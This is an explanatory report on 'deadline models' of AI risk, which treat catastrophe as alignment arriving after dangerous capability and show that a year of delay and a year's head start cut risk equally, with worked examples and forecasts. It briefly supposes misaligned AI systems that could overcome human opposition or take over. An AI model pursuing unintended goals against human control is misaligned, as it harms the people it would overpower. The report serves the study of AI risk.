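# Delaying dangerous AI or speeding up alignment: when a year gained on either side cuts risk equally

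## What does it mean for alignment to race a deadline?

AI alignment is the research problem of building AI systems whose goals match what people want from them. This is difficult even in toy settings. *AI safety and timelines*, an April 2022 essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of researchers who rewarded simulated creatures for speed and got tall creatures that fell over, because falling counted as moving fast. A badly chosen reward does little harm in a simulation, but the essay is concerned with systems that reason and plan at least as well as people, copy themselves far faster than people reproduce, and have goals that nobody intended. Enough of these systems, or a single one that was clever enough, could overcome all human opposition.

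Much of the argument about AI risk is therefore about whether researchers will learn to align a dangerously capable system before someone builds one. Deadline models are the simplest mathematical version of that question. In these models, catastrophe follows if the dangerous system is built before alignment is solved, and otherwise nothing goes wrong.

### Counting worlds

The model depends on two dates, both measured in years from today. The alignment date, S, is when a method first exists that makes dangerously capable AI safe, and it is infinite if nobody ever finds one. The capability date, C, is when AI capable of causing a catastrophe first exists. The gap, G = S − C, is the number of years by which alignment trails dangerous capability. A positive gap means catastrophe, and a negative one means that alignment arrived before dangerous capability.

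Nobody knows either date, so a deadline model considers many possible pairs of dates (S, C), each called a world. Here are six invented worlds, all equally likely, with dates in years from today.

| World | S | C | G | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | −4 | safe |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | +1 | catastrophe |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | −5 | safe |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | +8 | catastrophe |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | −2 | safe |
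| 6 | never | 9 | infinite | catastrophe |

Three of the six worlds end badly, so the risk is 3/6, or 50%. If some worlds were likelier than others, one would add up the probabilities of the losing worlds instead of counting rows. Either way the quantity is

risk = P(S > C) = P(G > 0).

World 2 is a near-tie. Taking a year off S or adding a year to C would save it, since either change shrinks the gap by one year. World 4 needs the gap to shrink by eight years, and no finite delay would save world 6.

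Separate forecasts for S and C do not determine the risk, because it also depends on how the dates are paired. If the dates in the table are paired early with early and late with late, as (3, 4), (6, 5), (10, 7), (12, 9), (18, 15), (never, 20), five of the six worlds are lost. If they are instead paired as (3, 7), (6, 9), (12, 15), (18, 20), (10, 4), (never, 5), only two are lost. The same twelve dates can give a risk anywhere from a third to five sixths. A deadline model is therefore a probability distribution over pairs of dates, and two separate distributions are enough only if one also states how the two dates depend on each other.

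### Why both dates are uncertain

The alignment date is hard to estimate because researchers disagree about the size of the job. Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic drew a scale of possible difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in computer science (which depends on new ideas more than on hours of work), to impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) attaches rough labour estimates to it, most of them drawn up with the help of chatbots. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has so far had somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000. The essay's guess, which it calls a gut feeling, is that alignment is harder than steam engines, probably easier than Apollo, and 10 to 20% done. At the field's present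 growth, that would become 25 to 50% in five years. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks that the job could well be Apollo-sized and that little evidence so far rules this out. The Apollo estimate is more than a hundred times the steam engine estimate, and at the "impossible" end of Olah's scale S is infinite.

The capability date is also uncertain. In a 2022 tournament that Rose Hadshar wrote up with the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute asked 169 people when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median of 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046.

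Forecasts also move quickly. Metaculus has for years asked when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. The Decoder describes this as a single system that can do tasks a typical college graduate finds easy, including completing the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture and playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median forecast fell from 2043 to 2037 in the few weeks around April 2022, and to 2028 by the end of that October. It was later as early as January 2026, and during 2026 it stood at September 2027.

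### An early version with numbers

Esben Kran of Apart Research, an AI safety research group, put figures into a deadline model in *Safety timelines*, posted on 19 September 2022. The post begins by describing how fourteen people in London that summer drew their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with a person's range of abilities) on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for the solution to alignment. Very few had ever thought about when alignment would be solved, and those few put it about fifteen years away, in 2037.

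Kran turned that answer into a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 2027 and 2047. For the capability date, Kran used the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI. The calculation repeatedly draws a random date from each distribution and checks which comes first. Alignment came first in 58.73% of draws, which leaves a risk of 41.27% in a pure deadline model.

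The post does not stop there, because a solution might not work and a late solution might not be fatal. Kran supposed that a solution would lead to human flourishing 90% of the time, and averaged 24 researchers' published estimates of the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, which came to 28.73%. For AGI arriving in a given year, the adjusted risk is then

28.73% × (1 − 0.9 × the probability that alignment has been solved by that year).

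With Kran's bell curve, the risk is about 25% if AGI arrives in 2027, 16% if it arrives in 2037, and 7% if it arrives in 2047. The inputs give an average risk, over every year in which AGI might arrive, of 28.73% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5873), or about 13.5%. This is a third of the figure from the pure deadline model.

Kran said in the post that all this was an illustration, with the bell curve there to show the method. A footnote concedes that many of the 24 estimates already take safety research into account, so the adjustment discounts for the same work twice. The estimates run from 0.00002% to 90%, and one of the researchers objected that the figure first listed for him described a very specific scenario. Another reader pointed out that drawing the two dates independently is hard to defend, since AI might help with alignment research, alignment results might speed up AGI, and an AI takeover would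 end human work on the problem. The reply accepted the point and repeated that the aim had been to show that such a probability can be calculated at all.

The numbers have two further problems. Because a bell curve has no earliest date, Kran's puts about 8% of its probability on alignment having been solved, unnoticed, before the post appeared. The 58.73% is also hard to reconcile with a median of 2028 for weakly general AI, which was the Metaculus median six weeks later. Half of the capability dates would then fall before 2028, and Kran's curve gives alignment at most an 18% chance of being ready by that year. Even if alignment came first in every case in the other half, the total would be 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 100%, or 59%, so reaching 58.73% would require nearly all of the later half to lie decades away. A capability forecast centred on 2040 with a ten-year spread gives 58%, and 2040 was the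 Metaculus median for the stronger kind of AGI that October. Perhaps the forecast had a very long tail, or perhaps the sampling used a different question from the one the post names.

The capability side has since advanced a long way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best humans without it. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

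If C falls at the end of 2027 and we leave Kran's curve for S unchanged, alignment has an 18% chance of being in time. Most of that 18% comes from dates before December 2026, which have passed without a solution. Removing those dates and rescaling the rest lowers the chance to about 3%. This figure reflects an old whiteboard guess more than the real world, but Lifland and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by judgement, writing that companies are not on track to align such a system.

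### What the model leaves out

In a deadline model, alignment is a single event at time S, when AI goes from unsafe to safe. Practitioners often describe a more gradual process. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve, and another Anthropic researcher says alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from the failures. If they are right, S is the time of the last of many improvements, or the time when safety reaches a level that someone has chosen to call sufficient. The simplification matters less if, as Eliezer Yudkowsky fears, there will not be enough time to iterate before AGI.

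The model also treats dangerous capability as a single threshold, but the candidates for it lie years apart. In 2026 the Metaculus crowd expected 28 months to pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, with a range from 8 months to nearly ten years. A superhuman AI researcher might not itself be able to cause a catastrophe, but Lifland and colleagues worry about it because a misaligned one, set to work on improving AI, would leave people in a very bad position. It is also hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *broad timelines* expects people to disagree for years about whether AI has reached the point where it could take over. A forecaster's choice of threshold can therefore move C by more than any single policy would.

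The third simplification is that the model leaves out everything else. Waiting does no harm in a deadline model, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that it can be fatal. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and finds that, for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The model also omits pandemics and nuclear wars, though in a later simulation that built on Kran's post, they can happen before dangerous AI arrives. Nor does the model allow for good or bad luck.

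This last omission is why P(S > C) is not the same thing as the chance of an AI catastrophe. The full accounting has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(S > C) × P(catastrophe if alignment is late) + P(S ≤ C) × P(catastrophe if alignment is in time).

A deadline model sets the first conditional probability to 1 and the second to 0. Kran's adjusted version sets the first to 28.73% and the second to about 2.9%, because one solution in ten fails.

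The Metaculus crowd evidently also puts the chance of catastrophe when alignment comes late well below 1. In April 2022 it gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve the "control problem", which covers alignment and also ways of restricting what an AI can do, before the first AGI. In a deadline model that would mean a risk of 90%. Yet the same crowd's answers to three other questions implied a chance of only about 4% that AI would wipe out all or nearly all of humanity this century. It gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe, a 20% chance that AI would be the cause, and a 67% chance that such a disaster would be that deadly. Even if the whole 4% came from cases where alignment was late, fewer than one in twenty of those cases would end that way. Extinction is a narrow measure, though, and the crowd also gave a 41% chance that superintelligence would not turn out well. The gap between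 the two kinds of forecast has persisted. By the autumn of 2024 the crowd's figure for a solution before weakly general AI, listed beside Haifisch's question about oracle superintelligence, had dropped to 1%, and in 2026 the crowd also gave a 1% chance of human extinction within five years of AGI.

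## Why does a year of delay cut risk exactly as much as a year's head start?

In World 2 of the six-world table, taking a year off S or adding a year to C makes the two dates equal. That counts as in time, so either change saves that world. The general result comes from making the same change in every world at once.

A shift is a change that moves one date by the same number of years, d, in every world and leaves the other date alone. A shift that brings the alignment date forward is a head start, and one that puts the capability date back is a delay. After a delay of d years, catastrophe happens in the worlds where

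S > C + d.

After a head start of d years, it happens in the worlds where

S − d > C.

Subtracting d from both sides of the first inequality gives the second, so both are equivalent to G > d and the risk is P(G > d) after either change. The two policies save the same worlds, those in which alignment would have come up to d years late (0 < G ≤ d).

The proof does not depend on how likely any world is. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 95% may disagree about how much a year would reduce it, but if both accept the deadline model, they must agree that a year gained on either side reduces it equally. The dates need not be independent either, so the objection that Kran drew them separately, though fair against the 41% figure, does not affect the equality.

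### Only the total counts

Suppose a research programme brings alignment forward by a years and a treaty delays dangerous AI by b years. Catastrophe then requires S − a > C + b, or equivalently G > a + b. The effect on risk therefore depends only on the sum a + b, and an extra year cuts risk equally on either side. In World 4, where the gap is eight years, a three-year head start plus a five-year delay would work as well as eight years of either.

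Carlsmith's case for slowing AI down, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that safety progress takes time. Handing the work to AI systems would speed it up, Carlsmith writes, but the amount of time they had would still matter. In a deadline model, that argument supports a head start just as strongly, because an extra year of work would rescue the same worlds as finishing a year sooner. Carlsmith wants both, and disagrees with campaigners who would all but abandon technical safety work to push for restraint. The deadline model gives no reason to favour either side at equal years, so the choice depends on which year is cheaper or easier to get.

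Shifting both dates equally does not change the risk. If a freeze stopped both capability and alignment work for a year, every date in the six-world table would be a year later, the gap in each world would stay the same, and three of the six worlds would still end badly.

Nobody ever solves alignment in World 6, so neither a head start nor a delay of d years can save it, since infinity minus d is still infinity. A permanent ban on dangerous AI would save it by making C infinite too. But neither a permanent ban nor a discovery that makes alignment solvable by some date is a shift by a finite number of years, so neither has an equivalent on the other side. The equality covers only finite shifts, and none of them can cut the risk below the probability of worlds like World 6.

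### The same probability in engineering

Engineers have worked with this probability since the 1950s. They call it the stress-strength model, and according to the textbook *The Stress-Strength Model And Its Generalizations*, Birnbaum was perhaps one of the first to study it in that form, in 1956. His example was a mass-produced component. Copies differ a little, so the strength of each one, meaning the stress at which it breaks, is random. The maximum stress it meets once installed is also random, and the component breaks if that stress exceeds its strength.

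The capability date corresponds to strength and the alignment date to stress. Making every component one unit stronger prevents the same breakages as taking one unit off every load, for the same reason that a delay saves the same worlds as a head start. Duke University's course notes on design under uncertainty (2026) use notation even closer to this report's, defining a "capacity gap" G as demand minus capacity and the failure probability as P[G > 0]. The textbook's more general version is the probability that a weighted sum of the random quantities plus a known constant is positive. A deadline model is the simple case S − C − d > 0, where a delay or a head start can enter only through the constant.

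*Estimation of Stress-Strength model in the Generalized Linear Failure Rate Distribution* (2013) lists quality control, medicine and psychology among the fields beyond machinery that use the method. One variant compares times instead of loads, as a deadline model does. In a competing-risks model, two events each have a date on which they would happen, and observers see only the earlier one. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) uses this approach to compute the stress-strength probability when the two times depend on each other. It takes the chance that one event happens at each moment while the other is still to come, and adds these chances up over all time.

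The later date in such a model is "latent". If dangerous AI arrives first and ends human research, alignment never happens, and S is the date on which research would have succeeded if it had continued. In World 2 the researchers were one year from finishing, so the gap is one year, and one more year would have saved them.

### A worked example with bell curves

Suppose S is normally distributed with a mean of 12 years from today and a standard deviation of 4 years, and C is normally distributed with a mean of 10 years from today and a standard deviation of 3 years. For now, the two are independent.

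The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal. Its mean is the difference of the means, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the variances. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (2025) uses the same fact to work out how likely one competitor is to rank above another when each has a noisy score. Here the gap has a mean of 12 − 10 = 2 years and a variance of 16 + 9 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

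risk = P(G > 0) = Φ(2/5) = Φ(0.4) = 65.5%.

A one-year delay moves the mean of C to 11, and a one-year head start moves the mean of S to 11. In both cases the gap between the means falls to 1 and the spread stays at 5, so the risk is Φ(1/5) = 57.9%, which is 7.6 percentage points lower than before. For any total shift of d years, the risk is Φ((2 − d)/5), which gives the following figures.

| Total shift, in years | Risk |
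|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5% |
| 1 | 57.9% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 42.1% |
| 5 | 27.4% |
| 10 | 5.5% |

A one-year delay combined with a one-year head start belongs in the row for two years. So does a two-year delay alone.

These dates are invented, and the capability date is probably too late. In October 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the first "general" AI system, a stronger kind than the "weakly general" one, was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The example's central date of late 2036 is after that whole range. Moving the bell curve for C to four years from today and leaving everything else unchanged gives a mean gap of eight years and a risk of 94.5%. A year gained on either side then cuts the risk to 91.9%, a drop of 2.6 points instead of 7.6. This calculation is crude because a curve that wide and that near puts 9% of its probability in the past.

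### Why the number of near-ties sets the size of the gain

The first year removes 7.6 points because 7.6% of the probability lies in worlds where alignment comes between zero and one year late. These are the near-tie worlds, and a shift of any size is worth exactly the probability of the worlds within its reach. For a small shift this becomes a simple formula. If f is the probability density of the gap, meaning the probability per year of gap, then

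reduction in risk ≈ f(0) × d.

In the example, f(0) is 0.074 per year, so an extra month on either side cuts risk by about 0.6 percentage points. The density is highest at the mean gap of two years, so the second and third years each cut risk by about 7.9 points, slightly more than the first. After that, each additional year cuts risk by less.

Other distributions give other patterns. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) shows that, for two random quantities equally likely to fall anywhere in the same interval, shifting one changes its chance of beating the other along a quadratic curve, which levels off when the shift equals the length of the interval. Suppose that S and C are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 20 years. The risk is 50% with no shift, and a shift of d years lowers it by d/20 − d²/800. The first year lowers the risk by 4.9 percentage points and the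 twentieth by about 0.1, because by then almost no near-ties remain.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that each additional year of alignment research might cut existential risk from AI by about 1%, and offers this as a reason for delay. If the deadline model is right, a one-year head start would cut risk by the same amount. The figure is an informal guess, but if the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years, a cut of one percentage point per year implies an expected gap of about ten years, in one direction or the other. The race would then be nearly decided already, so a year would seldom change the result. Alternatively, the race could be close, as in the worked example, but matter in only about one world in seven, with the others safe or doomed whatever anyone does.

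The gain shrinks in the same way if nobody ever solves alignment in some worlds. If that is true of 20% of worlds and the rest follow the example, the risk starts at 72.4% and one year lowers it to 66.3%. That drop of 6.1 points is four fifths of the 7.6 points in the example, and no finite shift can take the risk below 20%.

### What correlation changes

The two dates are probably not independent. A strong economy or a run of good ideas in machine learning might bring both forward, and a long stagnation might hold both back. With a correlation ρ between the dates, the variance of the gap in the example becomes

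16 + 9 − 2 × ρ × 4 × 3 = 25 − 24ρ.

The shift d does not appear in this expression. It changes only the mean, and by the same amount whether it delays dangerous AI or speeds up alignment. The two therefore cut risk equally at every correlation, though the size of the cut varies with the correlation.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Risk today | Risk after one year on either side | Reduction |
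|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.1 years | 62.9% | 56.5% | 6.4 points |
| 0 | 5.0 years | 65.5% | 57.9% | 7.6 points |
| 0.5 | 3.6 years | 71.0% | 60.9% | 10.1 points |
| 0.9 | 1.8 years | 86.1% | 70.6% | 15.5 points |

A positive correlation makes the gap more predictable. Alignment is two years late on average in this example, so a more predictable gap means a higher risk. It also puts more of the probability near two years and less at the extremes, so gaining a year on either side lets alignment arrive in time in more cases.

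That pattern depends on the average gap being small. If S had a mean of 16 instead of 12, alignment would be six years late on average. A one-year shift would then cut risk by 4.4 points with independent dates but only 0.3 points with a correlation of 0.9, because the gap would be close to six years in nearly every world and one year would rarely close it. A forecaster who believes that AI progress drives both dates therefore has to consider the average gap carefully before judging how much a year would reduce risk.

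When the mean gap is zero, a normal model gives a risk of 50% at any correlation. *A new unit-bimodal distribution based on correlated Birnbaum-Saunders random variables* (2024) finds the same for a skewed family of distributions that engineers use to model lifetimes. If the two variables have the same scale parameter, which in this family is also the median, the probability that one exceeds the other (the stress-strength probability) is one half whatever the correlation. The effect of a year still depends on the correlation. In the normal model with a zero mean gap, a year cuts risk by 7.9 percentage points if the dates are independent and by 10.9 if their correlation is 0.5, so two forecasters who both put the risk at 50% could differ by more than a third on how much a year would reduce it.

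A correlation of 0.5 means that worlds with a late C tend to have a late S. It does not mean that a government which delays dangerous AI by a year also delays alignment by some fraction of a year. That depends on how the government does it, for instance on whether alignment researchers can still get access to strong models. A policy that moves both dates is not a shift as defined here, so the table above does not apply to it.

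### When the result survives a more complicated model

The equality does not depend on the deadline model having only two outcomes. Let h(s, c) be the chance of catastrophe, or any other measure of harm, in a world where the alignment date is s and the capability date is c. A delay of length d changes this to h(s, c + d), and a head start of the same length changes it to h(s − d, c). These are equal for all s, c and d if and only if h depends only on the gap s − c.

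If h depends only on the gap, a delay of d and a head start of d give the same harm because both reduce the gap by d. The converse is also true. If the two changes always give the same harm, then h depends only on the gap. To see this, consider any two worlds with equal gaps, written as (s, c) for the earlier one and (s + d, c + d) for the later one. Both can be reached from a third world, (s + d, c), since a head start of d turns it into the earlier world and a delay of d turns it into the later one. The two changes give the same harm by assumption, so h(s, c) = h(s + d, c + d).

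The condition must hold in each possible world. For one particular set of probabilities, a delay and a head start could cut risk equally by coincidence, if extra harm in some worlds cancelled reduced harm in others. They are guaranteed to cut risk equally for every set of probabilities only if harm depends on the gap alone.

The two years therefore still cut risk equally if harm grows with lateness. If the chance of catastrophe rises by 10 percentage points for each year that alignment is late, up to certainty at ten years, the three late worlds in the six-world table have chances of 10%, 80% and 100%, and the average over all six is 31.7%. Either a year of delay or a year's head start lowers these chances to 0%, 70% and 100%, for an average of 28.3%. World 4 now benefits from the extra year, although one year is far too short to remove its risk entirely.

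Kran's adjusted calculation also passes the test, because its two chances of catastrophe, one if alignment comes late and one if it comes in time, don't depend on the date. With the bell curves from the worked example, a year gained on either side would lower Kran's adjusted risk by about two percentage points, from 19.8% to 17.9%.

The equality fails if the outcome depends on the date as well as on which comes first, alignment or dangerous AI. Suppose that after 20 years governments will have built defences that can contain even an unaligned AI. If alignment is due in year 22 (S = 22) and dangerous AI in year 19.5 (C = 19.5), a one-year delay moves dangerous AI to year 20.5, when the defences are ready, and prevents the catastrophe. A one-year head start moves alignment to year 21, which is still too late, so delay is much better here. Bostrom's argument about people who die while they wait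 for superintelligence favours the head start, because only a delay makes the wait longer.

### Levels instead of dates

Some writers compare safety with capability by level instead of by date. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a model in which an actor deploys AI safely if and only if its "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, is above its "capability frontier", the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, and general AI research raises the frontier. The paper argues that when actors race, they spend less time at each level of capability and so make less safety progress before reaching the next. In terms of dates, racing makes dangerous capability arrive sooner, which is the opposite of a delay.

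Delay can misleadingly look better than a head start in this picture. Suppose the frontier is at level 0 today and rises by three levels a year, while the safety range is at level 6 and rises by one. Only AI at level 12 or above can cause a catastrophe. The frontier reaches level 12 in year 4 and the safety range reaches it in year 6, so the gap is two years.

The outcome depends on where the safety range stands when the frontier reaches 12, and a one-year delay and a one-year head start each add one year of safety progress by that point. With the delay, the frontier reaches 12 in year 5, when the safety range is at 11. With the head start, it reaches 12 in year 4, and the safety range is again at 11. Both policies leave the actor one level short, and both would need a second year. The delay looks three times as good if we compare the curves in year 3, when both would otherwise stand at 9.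 A delay would have held the frontier at 6, a margin of three levels, while a head start would have raised the safety range to 10, a margin of one. The margins differ because the frontier rises faster than the safety range.

The result also holds if every level is dangerous in its own way, so that an actor needs the right safety method for each level before reaching it. Each level then has its own alignment date, capability date and gap, and catastrophe happens if any gap is positive. Delaying the whole frontier by d years takes d off every gap, including the largest, which decides the outcome. Giving the whole safety range a head start of d years does the same.

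### What "a year" has to mean

A shift moves a date by the same amount in every world, but most real policies do not. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and alignment arrives half a year after dangerous AI in the first and three years after it in the second. Without any policy, the risk is 100%. A one-year shift cuts it to 50%, because alignment then arrives in time in the first world but is still two years late in the second. A policy that adds nothing in the first world and two years in the second also adds one year on average, but the risk stays at 100% because alignment is still half a year late in the first world and one year late in the second.

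Where the time falls can matter more than how much of it there is. Gaining half a year in the first world and nothing in the second averages three months, yet it lowers the risk as much as gaining a full year in both. Saving both worlds would take a uniform shift of three years, but an uneven policy could do it with half a year in the first and three years in the second, an average of 1.75 years.

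A research programme and a pause that each gain a year on average may not cut risk equally. They are certain to do so if each adds the same amount of time in the same worlds, because the proof then applies to each world separately with its own value of d. Otherwise, someone has to check how much time each adds in worlds with gaps of different sizes.

A delay can gain more time in some worlds than in others. Carlsmith describes "burning a lead", in which a developer ahead of its rivals slows down and spends the time on safety. It can gain only as much time as its lead allows, which might be two years in one world and two months in another. If close races between companies tend to happen in worlds where alignment is also nearly finished, a two-month lead could be enough. If long leads occur mostly in worlds where alignment is decades away, burning them achieves little.

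The second case is a safety method that works on AGI but fails on superintelligence. Such a method postpones the danger from when AGI arrives to when superintelligence does. In April 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for that delay was six months, with about a one-in-four chance that it would be under seven weeks and about a one-in-four chance that it would be over 27 months. Because the range is so wide, the median is a poor guide to how much the method would cut risk.

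A head start and an equal delay cut risk by the same amount even though a head start cannot bring alignment forward to a date before today. This limit makes the head start shorter than planned in worlds where S is less than d, but it never changes whether alignment arrives before dangerous AI. Suppose alignment would arrive in 0.8 years and dangerous AI in 0.3, and the planned head start is one year. The actual head start can be only 0.8 years, but that makes alignment available today, before the dangerous AI. A one-year delay would have saved the same world. In general, the new alignment date is the larger of S − d and 0. Since dangerous AI does not exist yet, C is above 0, so the new date is later than C exactly when S − d is.

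Exponential distributions are a good check because they put no probability before today and a good deal just after it. *Shiha Distribution* (2026), which proposes a new distribution for reliability work, recovers the stress-strength formula for two exponential variables as a special case. If S and C are independent and exponential, with means of 12 and 10 years, the risk is 12/(12 + 10), or 54.5%. A one-year delay multiplies this by e^(−1/12), giving 50.2%. A one-year head start also gives 50.2%, even though it cannot run its full length in the 8% of worlds where alignment is less than a year away.

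A cut-off at any later date can make a year's delay cut risk more than a year's head start. Suppose that some experiment takes two years, however many people work on the problem, so alignment cannot arrive before year 2. In a world where alignment would arrive at S = 2.5 and dangerous AI at C = 1.8, a one-year delay moves dangerous AI to year 2.8, after alignment, and saves that world. A one-year head start would bring alignment forward to year 1.5, but the experiment holds it to year 2.0, which is 0.2 years too late.

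## What if a policy changes speed by a percentage instead of adding a year?

People often discuss the pace of AI in percentages. A grant programme might make safety research 10% faster, or a government might halve the speed of capability research. Multiplying a speed by a constant factor divides the time remaining by the same factor. If safety research runs m times as fast from today, alignment arrives at S/m instead of S. If capability research runs at 1/m of its planned speed from today, dangerous AI arrives at mC instead of C.

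Catastrophe then requires S/m > C if safety research speeds up, and S > mC if capability research slows down. Multiplying both sides of the first inequality by m gives the second, so the two policies prevent catastrophe in the same cases. The risk under either is P(S/C > m). As with shifts, this holds for any forecast of the two dates.

In World 2 of the six-world table, alignment arrives in year 6 and dangerous AI in year 5, a ratio of 1.2. Making safety research 20% faster brings alignment forward to year 5, and cutting capability speed by a sixth delays dangerous AI to year 6, so either policy saves that world. World 4 has a ratio of 3, so saving it requires tripling the speed of safety research or cutting the speed of capability research to a third. World 6 has an infinite ratio, so changing either speed by a finite factor can't save it.

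Ranking worlds by the gap between the arrival dates of alignment and dangerous AI can give a different order from ranking them by the ratio. If alignment is due in year 3 and dangerous AI in year 2, the gap is one year and the ratio is 1.5, so a one-year shift saves that world but a 20% speed-up of safety research does not. If they are due in years 30 and 25, the gap is five years and the ratio is 1.2, so the speed-up is enough and the one-year shift is not.

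### Which models have both symmetries?

Adding a year to C or taking a year off S cuts risk equally in any model where harm depends only on the gap S − C. By the same argument, dividing S or multiplying C by the same factor cuts risk equally in any model where harm depends only on the ratio S/C. Many models meet only one of these conditions. Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe rises by 10 percentage points for each year that alignment is late. In World 4, alignment arrives in year 12 and dangerous AI in year 4, so the chance is 80%. Doubling the speed of safety research makes alignment two years late and lowers the chance to 20%, while halving the speed of capability research makes alignment four years late and lowers the chance to 40%.

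Only one family of models passes both tests. For any two worlds in which alignment is late and the dates are finite, we can multiply both dates in one world by a constant so that its gap matches the other's, then move both dates by the same number of years so that the two worlds coincide. If neither step changes the harm, both worlds must have the same harm. The same reasoning applies to any two worlds in which alignment is early. So, exact ties aside, harm can take only two values, one for late alignment and one for alignment in time. Kran's adjusted calculation and the plain deadline model both belong to this family.

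### Percentages pair as reciprocals

A 10% speed-up of safety research divides S by 1.1. The equivalent slowdown of capability research multiplies C by 1.1, which means running that research at 1/1.1, or 90.9%, of its planned speed, a cut of 9.1%. The gap between the two percentages widens for larger changes.

| Cut in capability speed | Time until dangerous AI | Equal speed-up of safety research |
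|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 1.1 times as long | 10% |
| 20% | 1.25 times as long | 25% |
| 50% | twice as long | 100% |
| 75% | four times as long | 300% |
| 90% | ten times as long | 900% |

A slowdown therefore does more than a speed-up of the same percentage. In the bell-curve example, where alignment takes 12 years on average and dangerous AI takes 10, the risk starts at 65.5%. Making safety research 20% faster lowers it to 50.0%, and making capability research 20% slower lowers it to 46.4%. This difference comes from how percentages work, so it doesn't show that slowing capability is the better policy. The fair comparison for a 20% slowdown is a 25% speed-up.

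Percentage changes in speed multiply instead of adding as years do. If safety research runs 20% faster and capability research 20% slower, the combined factor is 1.2 × 1/0.8 = 1.5, and the outcome is bad only if alignment would otherwise have taken more than 1.5 times as long as dangerous AI.

### When both sides speed up

If AI tools double the speed of both kinds of research, S becomes S/2 and C becomes C/2. Their ratio stays the same, and so does the risk. If the tools speed up only capability research, the risk rises.

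Such changes in speed are already happening. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, since factors multiply and 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8.

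Anthropic's safety policy uses a multiple as well. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the company meets the policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration when capability progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors it may meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the METR report, thinks the company has already crossed it.

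If capability research across the industry now runs twice as fast as the bell-curve example assumed, and safety research has not changed, the risk rises from 65.5% to 94.9%. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the risk would be 82.5% to 98.2%. Safety research would have to speed up by the same factor to bring the risk back to 65.5%. METR's figure covers only one company, so it may overstate how much sooner dangerous AI will come, or understate it if a rival is moving faster.

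### Turning a percentage into years

A percentage and a year are different kinds of change, but near-tie worlds provide an exchange rate between them. Suppose that the two dates are independent, with probability densities f_S and f_C. The density of worlds in which both dates fall at about time t is f_S(t) × f_C(t). Adding this up over all t gives f(0), the density of the gap at zero, so the earlier formula for a small shift becomes

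reduction in risk ≈ d × ∫ f_S(t) f_C(t) dt.

A proportional change of size p (0.1 for 10%) gains p × t years in a world decided at time t. Worlds decided later gain more, and the sum becomes

reduction in risk ≈ p × ∫ t f_S(t) f_C(t) dt.

The two reductions are equal when d = p × t*, where

t* = ∫ t f_S(t) f_C(t) dt / ∫ f_S(t) f_C(t) dt.

This t* is the average date of the near-tie worlds. A small percentage change is worth that percentage of t*.

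If both dates follow bell curves, t* is the average of their means, each weighted by one over its variance, so the more certain date counts for more. In the example, t* is (12/16 + 10/9) / (1/16 + 1/9) = 10.7 years. A 10% change is therefore equivalent to a shift of about 1.07 years, which should cut the risk by 7.9 percentage points at 7.4 points per year. The exact calculation, P(S > 1.1C), gives a risk of 57.6%, which is also a drop of 7.9 points. The formula is only an approximation for a change this large. A shift of 1.04 years cuts risk by the same amount as the 10% change, because in this example the second year of a shift cuts risk slightly more than the first.

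If the two dates depend on each other, t* is still the average date of the near ties, but the formula uses their joint density instead of the product of their separate densities. With a correlation of 0.9 in the same example, the near ties come earlier, at 8.9 years on average, so a 10% change is worth about 0.9 years.

Converting percentages to years matters most when timelines are short. If the near ties lie about 20 years away, a 5% change is worth a year. If they lie only a year away, a 10% change is worth about five weeks, and gaining a whole year means doubling the time that capability research needs. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon should therefore value a 10% increase in safety research much less than someone who expects it in the 2040s, even if both agree on how much the money would speed up research.

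### A slip that is easy to make with exponential dates

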